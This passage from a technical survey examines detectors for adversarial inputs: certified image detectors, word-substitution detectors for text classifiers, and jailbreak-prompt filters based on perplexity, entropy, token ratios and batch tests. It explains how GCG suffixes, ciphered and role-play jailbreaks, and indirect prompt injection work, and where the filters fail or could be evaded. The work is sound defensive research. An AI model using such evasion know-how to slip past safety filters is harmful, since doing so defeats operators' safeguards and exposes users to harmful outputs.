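The last step uses the fact that margins are never negative, so the detector does not need the original image. It rejects every input whose margin is at most $\sqrt2 L\epsilon$, which includes every successful attack within the budget. With $L = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the threshold is about 0.71. An attack on an image with a margin of 0.4 can produce a wrong answer with a margin of at most 0.31. The detector also rejects any natural image whose margin is below 0.71.

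This guarantee requires a known value of $L$ that holds for all inputs. Zhang and colleagues used SortNet, a network whose design ensures that $L = 1$. For ordinary networks, computable bounds on $L$ are too loose to be useful, so Zhang and colleagues estimate $L$ separately for each input. The table gives false positive rates for the fully certified detector and for the simpler of the two detectors that use estimates of $L$.

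| $L_2$ budget | Fully certified: SortNet, CIFAR-10 | Estimated: SortNet, CIFAR-10 | Estimated: VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Estimated: ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 9.3% | 29.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% | 21.3% | 74.8% | 24.6% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% | 35.3% | 92.7% | 34.4% |
| 1.0 | 95.0% | 59.0% | 99.6% | 54.8% |

The fully certified detector catches every attack within the budget, but the budgets are small, and at an $L_2$ distance of 0.5 it already rejects more than half of all natural images. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each colour value by about 2.3 levels out of 255, well below the common limit of 8. The paper's discussion gives the fully certified detector a false positive rate of 35–41% at 0.5, but its results table lists those figures for the estimated detectors.

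Zhang and colleagues also claim that their test improves on the obvious alternative, which is to flag an input if its certified radius is smaller than the budget. On SortNet, at a budget of 0.3, that rule had a false positive rate of 59.0%, compared with 31.5% for the new test. However, the certified radius is $q(x)/(\sqrt2 L)$, so the two rules appear to be the same inequality written in two ways. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why the rates differ, so the lower false positive rates are uncertain until someone does.

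### When the bound is only an estimate

The simpler estimated detector runs its own attack on each input $z$ it receives. It takes up to ten gradient steps within the budget, trying to change the predicted class, and ends at a point $z'$. It then estimates

$$L' = \frac{q(z) - q(z')}{\sqrt2\,\epsilon}$$

and flags the input if $q(z) + q(z') \le \sqrt2 L' \epsilon$. Both margins refer to the class predicted for $z$, so $q(z')$ is negative if the class has changed. Substituting the estimate into the test leaves only $q(z') \le 0$. The detector therefore flags an input precisely when its own short attack changes the label or produces a tie. This is an affordable version of checking every nearby point, but a short search can miss a point that exists. On SortNet at a budget of 0.1, the estimated detector missed 1% of the attacks that the fully certified one is guaranteed to catch.

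The second detector also moves from the input to a nearby point where the margin is as large as possible. It flags inputs that lie far from this point relative to the margins. Its false positive rates are similar on the ordinary networks.

On VGG16, both detectors caught all the attacks in the main CIFAR-10 test, and 62–83% of those attacks count as formally certified in the paper, meaning that the estimate $L'$ was large enough for the proof to apply. Checking this requires the original image, which an operator does not have. The percentage therefore describes only attacks the researchers had already made and does not limit what a new attack can do.

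An adaptive attack that maximized the wrong class's margin confirmed this. The simpler detector still caught every such attack on CIFAR-10, but the certified share fell to between 3% and 24%. Using the largest of several estimates raised the certified share to at least 96.5%, but also raised the false positive rate in the main test by up to 5.8 percentage points.

On ImageNet, the same detector missed 12.6% of successful adaptive attacks at a budget of 0.1. The paper reports an overall evasion rate of 1.8%, which is lower mainly because the attack fooled the classifier only 14.1% of the time at that small budget. The attack also wasn't designed to make the detector's ten-step search fail, which would have been a harder test.

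The method transfers poorly to $L_\infty$ budgets. At a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit, the second detector caught all attacks on CIFAR-10 but also rejected 90.5% of natural images.

Making the classifier more robust helped far more than refining the estimate. After adversarial training of VGG16, the second detector's false positive rate at an $L_2$ budget of 0.5 fell from 93.6% to 32.2%, and the detector still caught more than 99% of attacks. We would expect this from Tramèr's result, because a detector this good requires much of the robustness that designers had hoped to avoid building into the classifier.

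## Detecting word substitutions in text classifiers

The detectors described so far rely on images being lists of numbers that an attacker can change by any amount. A text classifier, such as one that labels film reviews as positive or negative, instead receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can't move "good" 1/255 of the way toward "bad", because no such token exists. The network converts each token into a list of numbers, and an attacker can compute a gradient for those numbers, but a small step along the gradient usually ends at a point that corresponds to no token. The attacker therefore has to replace, insert or delete whole words or characters.

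### What counts as a small change

Counting the altered words gives a distance like $L_0$ for images, but one edit can reverse the meaning of a sentence, for example by deleting "not". Attacks on text therefore also try to preserve the meaning. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, define a successful adversarial text $x'$ by

$$C^*(x) = C(x) \neq C(x'), \qquad r_i(x, x') = 1 \text{ for every } i,$$

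where $C$ is the classifier, $C^*(x)$ is the correct label, and $r_i$ equals 1 if the two texts meet the $i$-th similarity requirement. The formula does not require $x'$ to have the same correct label as $x$. It leaves that to the similarity requirements.

*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of an attack on RoBERTa, a pretrained language model adapted to classify reviews. The model labelled "first good then bothersome" as negative with 74.5% confidence. When the attack replaced "bothersome" with "galling", the label changed to positive with 88.7% confidence, although both versions are complaints.

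Other substitutions preserve the meaning less well. In the same experiments, an attack replaced "smart" and "sweet" with "impertinent" and "odoriferous" in a text about a romantic comedy. The classifier then leaned towards negative, which is arguably a fair reading of the new text. Some texts that count as adversarial in these tests may therefore have been classified reasonably, but flagging them still counts as a correct detection.

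Most of the attacks rank words by their influence on the prediction, then try substitutes until the predicted label changes. The table lists four of them, with their success rates against BERT, another pretrained language model. IMDb contains film reviews with a median length of 161 words, and SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, with a median length of 16 words. The similarity score compares a separate language model's encodings of the original and altered texts.

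| Attack | Source of substitutes | Minimum similarity | Success on IMDb | Success on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Words with similar embeddings | 0.84 | 99% | 96% |
| PWWS | WordNet, a dictionary of synonyms | None | 97% | 87% |
| BAE | A language model's guesses from context | 0.94 | 64% | 61% |
| TF-adjusted | As TextFooler, with stricter limits | 0.98 | 11% | 5% |

TF-adjusted is TextFooler with stricter requirements for how similar the altered text must be to the original, and its success rate on IMDb is about a ninth as high. Success rates for text attacks therefore mean little unless the similarity requirements are stated, just as success rates for image attacks need a stated perturbation budget.

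### Replacing rare words with common ones

Mozes and colleagues noticed that attacks tend to choose rare substitutes. For PWWS on IMDb, the substitutes were on average about a twelfth as frequent in the classifier's training data as the words they replaced. Their detector, frequency-guided word substitutions (FGWS), reverses this step:

1. Select every word whose frequency in the training data is below a threshold.
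2. Collect the word's synonyms from WordNet and the words with the most similar embeddings.
3. Replace the word with the most frequent of these candidates, provided that the candidate is more frequent than the word itself.
4. Classify both versions, and flag the text if confidence in the originally predicted class falls by more than a second threshold.

In the example, FGWS replaced "galling" with "annoying", and confidence in the positive class fell from 88.7% to 8.7%. The method is the text counterpart of feature squeezing, using common words instead of coarse colour levels.

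Mozes and colleagues set the second threshold so that FGWS flagged at most 10% of natural validation texts. On IMDb, it detected 76.4% of successful PWWS attacks and 81.5% of those from a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates a text and keeps the best versions. The false positive rate was 9.3%. On SST-2, the detection rates were 65.6% and 57.0%, and the false positive rate was 11.4%.

FGWS misses attacks whose substitutes are common enough. One attack changed the label of an IMDb review by replacing "old" with "ancient", a word that occurs about 160 times in the training data. FGWS left the review unchanged, so the review's score was zero. When Mozes and colleagues restricted the attacks to substitutes as frequent as the original words, the attacks became much less successful because few candidates remained. The researchers left open whether FGWS could detect the ones that still worked.

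Rare words in natural text cause the opposite error, a false alarm. In a review that mentioned the skateboarder Tony Hawk, FGWS changed the name to "kevin pitch" and replaced several other words. These changes flipped the predicted label from negative to positive, so FGWS wrongly flagged the review as adversarial.

### Density of the classifier's features

Yoo and colleagues adapted the Mahalanobis detector to text. Their method, robust density estimation (RDE), uses the 768 activations before the classifier's output layer and assumes that the activations of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. Some directions in this 768-dimensional space had a variance of only about $10^{-12}$ in the training data, so dividing by the variance turns tiny estimation errors into very large distances.

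RDE therefore first reduces the activations to 100 numbers with kernel PCA, a version of principal component analysis that can follow curved patterns. It then estimates each class's mean and covariance from the slightly more than half of the training examples that lie closest together, so that outliers do not distort them. If $z$ is the reduced list for a new text and $\hat y$ its predicted class, the score is, up to a constant,

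$$s(x) = (z-\mu_{\hat y})^\top \Sigma_{\hat y}^{-1}(z-\mu_{\hat y}) + \ln\det\Sigma_{\hat y}.$$

The first term is the squared Mahalanobis distance. The second accounts for each class having its own covariance matrix, since a widely spread class has a lower density even at its centre. Building the score requires no adversarial examples.

The table gives detection rates for attacks on BERT at a 10% false positive rate. "Plain Gaussian" is the same method without the two corrections. TF-adjusted has no row for SST-2 because it produced only about 80 successful attacks on that dataset.

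| Texts | Attack | FGWS | Plain Gaussian | RDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | TextFooler | 84.6% | 86.3% | 96.6% |
| IMDb | PWWS | 88.2% | 75.7% | 87.8% |
| IMDb | BAE | 62.1% | 81.8% | 93.8% |
| IMDb | TF-adjusted | 72.6% | 88.3% | 98.8% |
| SST-2 | TextFooler | 60.8% | 33.3% | 66.1% |
| SST-2 | PWWS | 79.9% | 23.2% | 54.3% |
| SST-2 | BAE | 34.7% | 32.6% | 48.0% |

FGWS is much less effective against BAE and TF-adjusted, two attacks whose substitutes fit the context better, but RDE shows no such drop on IMDb. Both detectors do worse on short sentences. Yoo and colleagues define detection rate in a way that describes precision, but their F1 scores, which combine precision and detection rate, match the reported detection rates only if those are true positive rates.

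The main tests left out failed attacks. When Yoo and colleagues counted these as adversarial too, RDE's AUC dropped sharply for BAE and TF-adjusted, two attacks that often fail. Some failed attacks are almost identical to natural text, so no detector could be expected to tell the two apart.

Yoo and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the type of detector but not its parameters. This attacker keeps replacing words until the classifier is at least 90% confident in the wrong class, which moves the text deeper into that class's region. On IMDb, RDE's AUC fell from 95.2–98.6% to 92.0–94.7%. FGWS improved slightly, probably because the attack changed more words. Requiring 99% confidence evaded RDE but caused more grammatical errors and preserved less of the original meaning. Neither attack searched for texts with a low RDE score, so it remains unclear how well RDE would withstand an attacker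 with perfect knowledge.

### Removing one word at a time

Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, trained a classifier on adversarial examples, as Metzen and colleagues did for images, but gave it the logits' reaction to small changes as input. For each word $x_i$, they replace the word with a marker for an unknown word and compute

$$\mathrm{WDR}(x_i) = Z(x \setminus x_i)_{y^*} - \max_{y \neq y^*} Z(x \setminus x_i)_y,$$

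where $y^*$ is the class predicted for the full text. The result, the word-level differential reaction (WDR), is negative if the prediction changes without the word.

In one example, an attack on a negative review changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", and the classifier labelled the result positive. Without "tough", the logits were −1.50 for positive and 2.14 for negative, so the WDR was −3.64. Removing "silly" gave a WDR of −2.75, and removing the unchanged word "absolutely" gave 0.79. In the original review, even removing "worst" left a WDR of 3.43.

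The detector sorts the values for all words, pads the list with zeros to a fixed length and passes it to XGBoost. Mosca and colleagues trained it on 1,500 natural and 1,500 PWWS texts from IMDb. It detected 95.2% of PWWS attacks with 10.5% false positives. Lowering the threshold raised the detection rate to 98.4% and the false positive rate to 17.7%. Mosca and colleagues describe the drop in precision as small, from 92.5% to 91.5%, but those figures match an average over both classes. The share of alarms that were correct fell from about 90% to 85% on a test set that was half adversarial.

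Without retraining, the detector also caught 97.3% of TextFooler attacks and 96.3% of BAE attacks on IMDb. The F1 score for BAE implies that it flagged about a fifth of the natural reviews in that test. On Rotten Tomatoes, a collection of short reviews, it flagged more than a third of the natural reviews. Mosca and colleagues explain that the classification of a short review may depend on one or two words even if nobody has altered the review. They did not test the detector against attackers who know about it, leaving this to future work. Such an attacker could try to spread the effect over many words, so that removing any one of them changes little.

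### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) also masks words one at a time, but measures how far the text's average activations move instead of how the logits change. It masks the 20 words with the largest gradients and passes the sequence of distances to a small recurrent network trained on adversarial examples. On average, the activations moved about 1.9 times as far for adversarial texts as for natural ones. Masking random words gave almost the same ratio, so the instability is not confined to the most influential words.

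Accuracy ranges from 75.5% to 96.8% across 18 settings, although the paper claims over 85%. The five settings below 85% all use BERT-Attack, which chooses substitutes by context. In every test with that attack, one of the two older detectors did at least slightly better. The detector mostly transferred well to new attacks. The one clear exception was when it was trained on character-level typos, where its F1 score was 0.943 on typos but only 0.649 on BERT-Attack.

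*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids training on adversarial examples. It uses ELECTRA, a language model trained to recognise which words in a text another model had replaced, which closely resembles finding an attacker's substitutions. The detector masks the five most suspicious tokens and flags the text if the classifier's confidence in its original answer changes by more than about 0.3.

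At a 10% false positive rate, RTD-Guard detected 96.3–100% of adversarial texts across three text collections and four attack methods. In the same tests, the ranges were 91.4–100% for the WDR detector, 83.8–98.7% for RDE and 62.1–91.0% for FGWS. RTD-Guard needs only two queries to the classifier, whereas WDR needs one per word. On 2,444 news texts, RTD-Guard took 35 seconds and WDR took 384.

These tests did not include SST-2, where the older detectors had struggled. Masking five tokens removes nearly a third of a 16-word sentence, which could easily change the prediction even if the sentence is natural. A 10% false positive rate is also high for most uses. If one review in a hundred is adversarial, only about 9% of the flagged reviews will be adversarial, even with a detection rate of 98%. Zhu and colleagues' stated threat model covers attackers who query the classifier, but not attackers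 who choose substitutes that ELECTRA would classify as natural.

### Assumptions that prompts do not meet

All these methods assume a natural reference distribution. FGWS counts words in the classifier's training data, and RDE measures density in the same data. The assumption is reasonable for film reviews, which resemble one another. Prompts to a general-purpose language model may contain program code, tables, names or several languages, so unusual words are normal, and false alarms like the one for Tony Hawk would be common. A reference set collected from one group of users may not suit another group.

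The methods also need a fixed set of classes, and testing them requires an original text with a known correct label. RDE compares a text with its predicted class, and the other detectors measure how the prediction or activations change when words change. An open-ended prompt can have many acceptable answers and no single correct label or confidence score to track. One could sort the answers into two classes, "complied" and "refused", but masking a word may change the request and therefore which class is correct.

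Finally, a substitution attack makes a small edit to a natural text, so undoing the edit usually restores the right answer. A jailbreak prompt is meant to make a language model give an answer that its developers trained it to refuse, and an attacker can write one from scratch at any length. An attacker can also append an adversarial suffix, a string found by automated search, to an existing request. The suffix need not be short or read naturally, and removing it leaves a request that was harmful from the start, whereas undoing a word substitution leaves an ordinary film review.

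## Screening prompts by perplexity and other text statistics

A prompt is the text that a user or a program sends to a language model. People write many jailbreak prompts by hand, for example by writing a story around a request that the model would normally refuse. Others consist of a plainly harmful request followed by an adversarial suffix, which a program finds by search.

The best-known search method is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It alters the suffix token by token and keeps the changes that make the model more likely to comply. The procedure doesn't favour readable text, so the suffix is usually a jumble of word fragments, punctuation and scraps of code. No person would write such a string, so statistical tests are well suited to detecting it.

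Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, point out that people do not check prompts by eye, so an attacker gains little by keeping the change small. The usual perturbation budget therefore does not apply, and they propose limiting the attacker's computation instead. The search they used as a benchmark took 513,000 model evaluations, and they estimate that such attacks take 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on images.

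### Perplexity and windows

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens before it. Perplexity summarises how improbable the model finds a text of $t$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

If a model assigns each token in a prompt a probability of 0.25, the prompt's perplexity is 4, the same as if each token were drawn from four equally likely options.

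Suppose a prompt has 36 tokens with a probability of 0.25 each, followed by 4 strange tokens with a probability of 0.001 each. The average negative log probability is (36 × 1.386 + 4 × 6.908)/40 = 1.94, so the strange tokens raise the perplexity of the whole prompt only from 4 to about 6.9. Many harmless prompts have a higher perplexity than that. But a window that covers only the last four tokens has a perplexity of 1,000.

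Filters therefore often divide the prompt into short windows and use the highest score. With 76 ordinary tokens instead of 36, the perplexity of the whole prompt would fall to 5.3, but the highest window score would still be 1,000. The window's length also matters, because a window that covers the last ten tokens includes six ordinary ones and has a perplexity of only 36.

### The first filters

Jain and colleagues tested one perplexity filter on the whole prompt and another on windows of ten tokens. They set each threshold at the highest value among the original requests, without suffixes, in AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Both filters therefore let all of these requests through and left the model to refuse them. Across five models, the windowed filter caught every prompt with a GCG suffix. The whole-prompt filter missed 1% of those aimed at one model and none of those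 aimed at the other four.

The filters also flagged many ordinary instructions. The table shows the share of prompts flagged in AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday requests, when each model computed the perplexities itself.

| Model | Whole prompt | Windows of ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT | 7.6% | 7.1% |
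| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

Jain and colleagues round this to about one prompt in ten and call the loss untenable. Setting the threshold from AdvBench requests probably contributed to the loss, because those requests are mostly single, tidy English sentences and everyday prompts vary much more. They suggest that an operator could apply a second defence, such as paraphrasing, to flagged prompts instead of rejecting them.

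Jain and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the filter and searches for a suffix with both low perplexity and the desired effect. This resembles the joint attack that Metzen and colleagues used on an image classifier and its detector, but the text search had trouble meeting both aims. Suffixes that almost always passed the plain filter passed the windowed one only 20% of the time, and a better variant passed 32% of the time. When the search put more weight on low perplexity, the suffixes soon became useless. Jain and colleagues attributed this to the weakness of search methods for text and left open whether better methods would follow.

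In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) tried to reduce the false alarms. They generated 1,407 prompts with GCG and scored them with GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. Some of the exceptions still contained the search's starting string, one punctuation mark repeated many times, and scored below 18. Repetition is easy for a language model to predict, so a string can look odd to a person and still have low perplexity. Alon and Kamfonas excluded these prompts because the starting string did not work as an attack.

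For comparison, Alon and Kamfonas collected about 175,000 ordinary prompts. Some had perplexities ten times as high as the adversarial prompts, but most of these were very short, whereas a prompt with an adversarial suffix is always fairly long. They therefore trained LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, on each prompt's perplexity and length in tokens. They compared it with simple thresholds using the F2 score, which combines precision and detection rate but gives more weight to detection rate.

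| Detector | All attacks | Without human-written attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

The trained classifier caught 355 of the 359 suffix prompts in the test set, and its scores imply only about one false alarm among 26,000 ordinary prompts. If the threshold of 400 caught practically every suffix, its score implies around 270 false alarms, or 1% of the ordinary prompts. Even in this test, that would be about three false alarms for every four correct ones.

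The classifier raised almost no false alarms, but this may not hold on real traffic. Two thirds of the ordinary prompts came from a single collection of instructions, and many of the others began with the same fixed wording. Alon and Kamfonas acknowledge that data closer to real use would be better. The classifier also missed all 23 human-written jailbreak prompts in the test set.

### Judging each token

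A score for the whole prompt does not show where the suffix begins. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, label every token as ordinary ($c_i = 0$) or adversarial ($c_i = 1$). They assume that ordinary tokens follow the language model's probabilities $p_{0,i}$ and that adversarial ones are random draws from all printable tokens, each with the same probability $p_1$. The best labelling minimises

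$$-\sum_{i}\big[(1-c_i)\ln p_{0,i} + c_i \ln p_1\big] + \lambda\sum_{i}|c_{i+1}-c_i| + \mu\sum_i c_i.$$

The first sum is lowest when each token gets the label under which it is more probable. The second adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for every switch between ordinary and adversarial text, because adversarial suffixes are unbroken stretches of tokens. The third controls how readily the method labels any token adversarial. An algorithm can find the best labelling in time proportional to the prompt's length.

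With 50,000 printable tokens, $p_1 = 0.00002$. At the default settings $\lambda = 20$ and $\mu = -1$, flagging a token to which the model gives a probability of one in ten million lowers the objective by $\ln 200 + 1 \approx 6.3$. A single such token in the middle of a sentence, perhaps a rare surname, stays unflagged because the two switches needed to flag it would add 40 to the objective. Flagging a run of these tokens lowers the objective overall only if there are at least seven in a row, or four at the end of the prompt, where only one switch is needed.

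The method would not flag the four strange tokens in the earlier example. Their probability of 0.001 is fifty times $p_1$, so the method treats them as ordinary words. It detects text that is close to random, so it would miss a suffix made of merely unusual words.

A second version computes the probability that each token is adversarial, and from these the probability that the prompt contains any adversarial token. Hu and colleagues tested both versions on 107 requests with GCG suffixes and 107 without. Both versions labeled every prompt correctly, even with the smallest GPT-2, which runs on an ordinary processor. Using that model with the default settings flagged 98% of the suffix tokens, and about 90% of the flagged tokens belonged to a suffix.

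The perfect score is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. There were no false alarms among 107 prompts, but the true rate could still be almost 3%. The harmless-looking half of the test also consisted of the same kind of short English requests as the other half, with no pasted code or foreign text of the kind that had caused trouble for Alon and Kamfonas.

### Counting characters per token

Some jailbreak prompts hide the request in a cipher or encoding that the model can decode but a safety filter cannot. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) detects such text without a language model, using only the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Tokenizers learn their vocabulary by merging character sequences that often occur together, so common words become single tokens, while enciphered words break into small pieces.

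In one example, an English passage of 613 characters is split into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. Encoding it with a letter-substitution cipher leaves the number of characters unchanged but raises the number of tokens to 294, which lowers the average to 2.1. The filter flags a text if its average falls below a threshold between 2.69 and 2.92, depending on the tokenizer. The test adds almost no computation because every language model already tokenizes its input.

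Zychlinski and Kainan applied five encodings to about 20,000 English prompts and tested four tokenizers. Accuracy was between 99.1% and 99.8% for each encoding. For a given tokenizer, four of the five encodings had the same accuracy. Every comparison used the same ordinary prompts, so this suggests that nearly all the errors were ordinary prompts misclassified as encoded. If so, the false positive rate was between 0.4% and 1.2%, depending on the tokenizer.

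The filter works on texts as short as about three tokens, so an operator can slide it along a longer prompt to find an encoded part. However, it tests only for encoding, so it would also flag a programmer's harmless prompt that contains an encoded file. Zychlinski and Kainan did not test it on adversarial suffixes.

Ordinary Chinese and Arabic text also has few characters per token, so it can trigger a false alarm. Zychlinski and Kainan propose running a second tokenizer, GPT-2's, which often splits a single Chinese character into several tokens. If one decodes each token separately, the combined length exceeds that of the original text. A greeting of three Chinese characters, for example, becomes six tokens, each of which decodes to at least one character. For English, encoded or not, the two lengths are equal. Comparing them can thus identify Chinese or Arabic text and prevent the false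 alarm, but it does not determine whether that text is itself encoded.

### Ordinary prompts that look odd

Perplexity measures how well a particular language model predicts a text, and ordinary prompts can be hard to predict for many reasons. Alon and Kamfonas found high values for program code, mathematical expressions, non-English words, misspellings and unusual symbols, especially in short prompts. Perplexity could not be computed for one-word replies such as "yes" or "continue", which make sense only within a conversation, because there was no earlier token to predict them from.

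*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers a related attack, in which someone hides instructions in an email or other material that the model retrieves. The paper describes plain and windowed perplexity filters for detecting these instructions and predicts false positives on code, web addresses and mathematics.

A single typing error can raise a sentence's perplexity enough for a filter to flag it. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), GPT-2 assigns a perplexity of 137 to "This film is good", 237 to "This film is bad", and 1,045 to "This film is goodd". The extra letter does not change the meaning, but it puts the sentence above the threshold of about 1,000 that worked best for Alon and Kamfonas.

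In a long prompt, the surrounding words would dilute the effect of such an error, just as they dilute the effect of a short suffix. Scoring the prompt in windows undoes the dilution in both cases, so a filter that can find four strange tokens in a page of text can also flag a misspelled name, a product code or a phrase in another language. Requiring a longer stretch of odd tokens, as Hu and colleagues do, avoids some of these false alarms but not those caused by a pasted block of code.

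A larger reference model trained on many languages and on code should reduce false alarms on code and non-English text, because it would assign more of such text a high probability. An operator could also set separate thresholds for code and for each common language, but would need to collect enough ordinary examples of each. A single threshold set on English prose would produce false alarms mostly for programmers and people who write in less common languages.

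### Suffixes that read like ordinary text

The difficulty that Jain and colleagues observed did not last, because after 2023 researchers developed search methods that favour readable suffixes. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) collected 1,012 prompts with suffixes from five families of attack, including GCG and several newer methods. They then chose 1,012 harmless prompts with perplexities that matched those of the more fluent attacks, taking half of them from a multilingual collection.

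On this set, whole-prompt perplexity had an AUC of 0.46 with LLaMA-2-7B, slightly worse than guessing. This is largely because of how the researchers selected the harmless prompts, so perplexity could still be useful on typical traffic. But many harmless prompts have perplexities as high as those of fluent attacks, so a filter strict enough to catch the attacks would flag these prompts too.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues replaced perplexity with entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is before it receives the next token:

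$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\ln p(v \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that the next token has a probability of 0.5. If the other half of the probability belongs to one alternative, the entropy is 0.69. If it is spread evenly over 1,000 alternatives, the entropy is 4.15. The token contributes equally to perplexity in both cases. A fluent suffix can therefore consist of fairly probable tokens and still keep the model unusually uncertain about what comes next.

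The detector compares each entropy with those in the system prompt, the fixed instructions that an operator places before the user's text. It subtracts their median and divides by a measure of their spread, which gives a standardised value $Z_t$. It then keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero:

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t).$$

If $Z_t$ alternates between +1 and −1, the running total keeps returning to zero, but if $Z_t$ stays at +0.5 for 30 tokens, the total reaches 15. The detector raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold, so a small but lasting rise is more likely to trigger it than a single rare word. The last point at which the total was zero gives an estimate of where the suffix begins.

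With LLaMA-2-7B, this detector had an AUC of 0.88 and an F1 score of 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the best windowed perplexity filter. It also beat the windowed filters on five other models. About 80% of its alarms came inside the suffix, compared with 17–46% for windowed perplexity. However, if its misses and false alarms were about equally common, an F1 score of 0.82 would mean that it flagged 18% of the harmless prompts. Alshaalan and Rodrigues also propose using it to choose which prompts a slower trained classifier should examine. This reduced that classifier's work by 17–22% on mostly harmless traffic.

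The attacks in this test were designed to make the model comply, to produce readable text and, in some cases, to evade a trained classifier. None of the five attack families was designed to keep the entropy steady, so the results resemble those for image detectors tested against attackers who do not know about the detector.

### Jailbreak prompts without a suffix

Such statistics have even less to detect in human-written jailbreak prompts. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (August 2026), Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy audited six defences, including a perplexity filter with a sliding window of ten tokens. They gathered 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources. The prompts used devices such as role play, invented characters and hypothetical situations, and they read like ordinary English. Testing them on six openly available models at five thresholds produced 3,000 records. The perplexity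 filter flagged none of the records, including the 346 that were successful jailbreaks.

The number of records makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because all of them come from the same 100 prompts, and a detector that flags nothing at its lowest threshold must also flag nothing at the higher ones. Zero detections in 100 prompts would still be compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 3%. Pratap and colleagues also define the jailbreaks they study as fluent text with a perplexity in the ordinary range, so the filter was unlikely to detect them.

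The paper says that a "token-ratio heuristic" filtered another 803 records without any score above the threshold, but does not explain how this fits with a detector that never fired. It is also unclear why the success rates differ with and without the filter. Microsoft's Phi-4 complied with 24% of the prompts without a defence and 11% with the filter, while Google's Gemma 4 went from 0% to 5%. A filter cannot make a model more likely to comply, so at least Gemma's increase must have another cause, such as chance differences between runs.

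The filter is still inadequate against these prompts, which were already public and which nobody had adapted to evade it. Alon and Kamfonas had found the same problem in 2023, when their classifier missed all 23 human-written prompts. Such prompts are harmful because of their meaning, and a request phrased as a scene from a novel can be as predictable, word for word, as a real novel. Lowering the threshold enough to catch these prompts would also reject much of the ordinary traffic.

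### Tests on batches of prompts

A set of prompts might reveal a pattern that no single prompt does, as with the two-sample tests for images. Researchers seem to have published little on using such tests against jailbreak prompts. The closest work deals with model extraction, in which an attacker sends a service many queries and trains a copy of the model on its answers. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) test for these attacks with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance between distributions that Grosse and colleagues used on images.

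The method first converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares a window of 1,500 incoming queries with each of 20 equally large batches of past ordinary queries and averages the results. The threshold is the 95th percentile of results from comparing ordinary batches with each other, so the designer needs no examples of attacks. The table gives average results for 14 pairs of attack and ordinary queries.

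| Share of attack queries in the window | Windows flagged |
|---|---|
| 0% (false positives) | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

The false positive rate is well below the nominal 5%, probably because an average over 20 comparisons varies less than the single comparisons that set the threshold. When attack queries make up 5% of the window, or 75 queries, the test still misses two windows in five. Attack queries built from templates or limited to one specialist subject were easier to detect than those drawn from Wikipedia text, which were closer in meaning to the ordinary queries.

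These results probably overstate how well the method would detect jailbreaks. Extraction requires many queries, often with a common subject or form, which produces the shift the test measures. A jailbreak can succeed with one prompt, and one prompt among 1,500 would hardly change the average. The test would be better suited to detecting the search for a suffix, which can take hundreds of thousands of attempts. But Jain and colleagues note that attackers can search on an openly available model and transfer the result, so the target's operator never receives the failed attempts.

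Other recent two-sample tests on language models have different targets. *AgentProv* (2026) compares the tools two models choose when given the same requests. *ASK-NN* (2026) looks for gradual changes in a stream of text, and *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts by Multi-Population Aware Optimization for Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2024) separates human from machine writing. Any such test applied to incoming prompts would also set off alarms when a news event, a school holiday or a new group of customers changed what people ask about.

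## Training detectors on prompts and on model activations

Image detectors look for traces of tampering, while most prompt classifiers classify a text by what it tells the model to do. Some detect harmful requests, and others detect whether an email or web page that the model retrieves contains instructions the user never gave. Because the text does not have to look unusual to be flagged, these classifiers can in principle catch the fluent jailbreak prompts that perplexity filters miss.

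A detector with this target doesn't have to find a small edit or compare the input with an original. A harmful request counts as a detection with or without an adversarial suffix. A second classifier can also check the model's answer and block it if it is harmful. This check would be useless for image classifiers, because the answer "dog" looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

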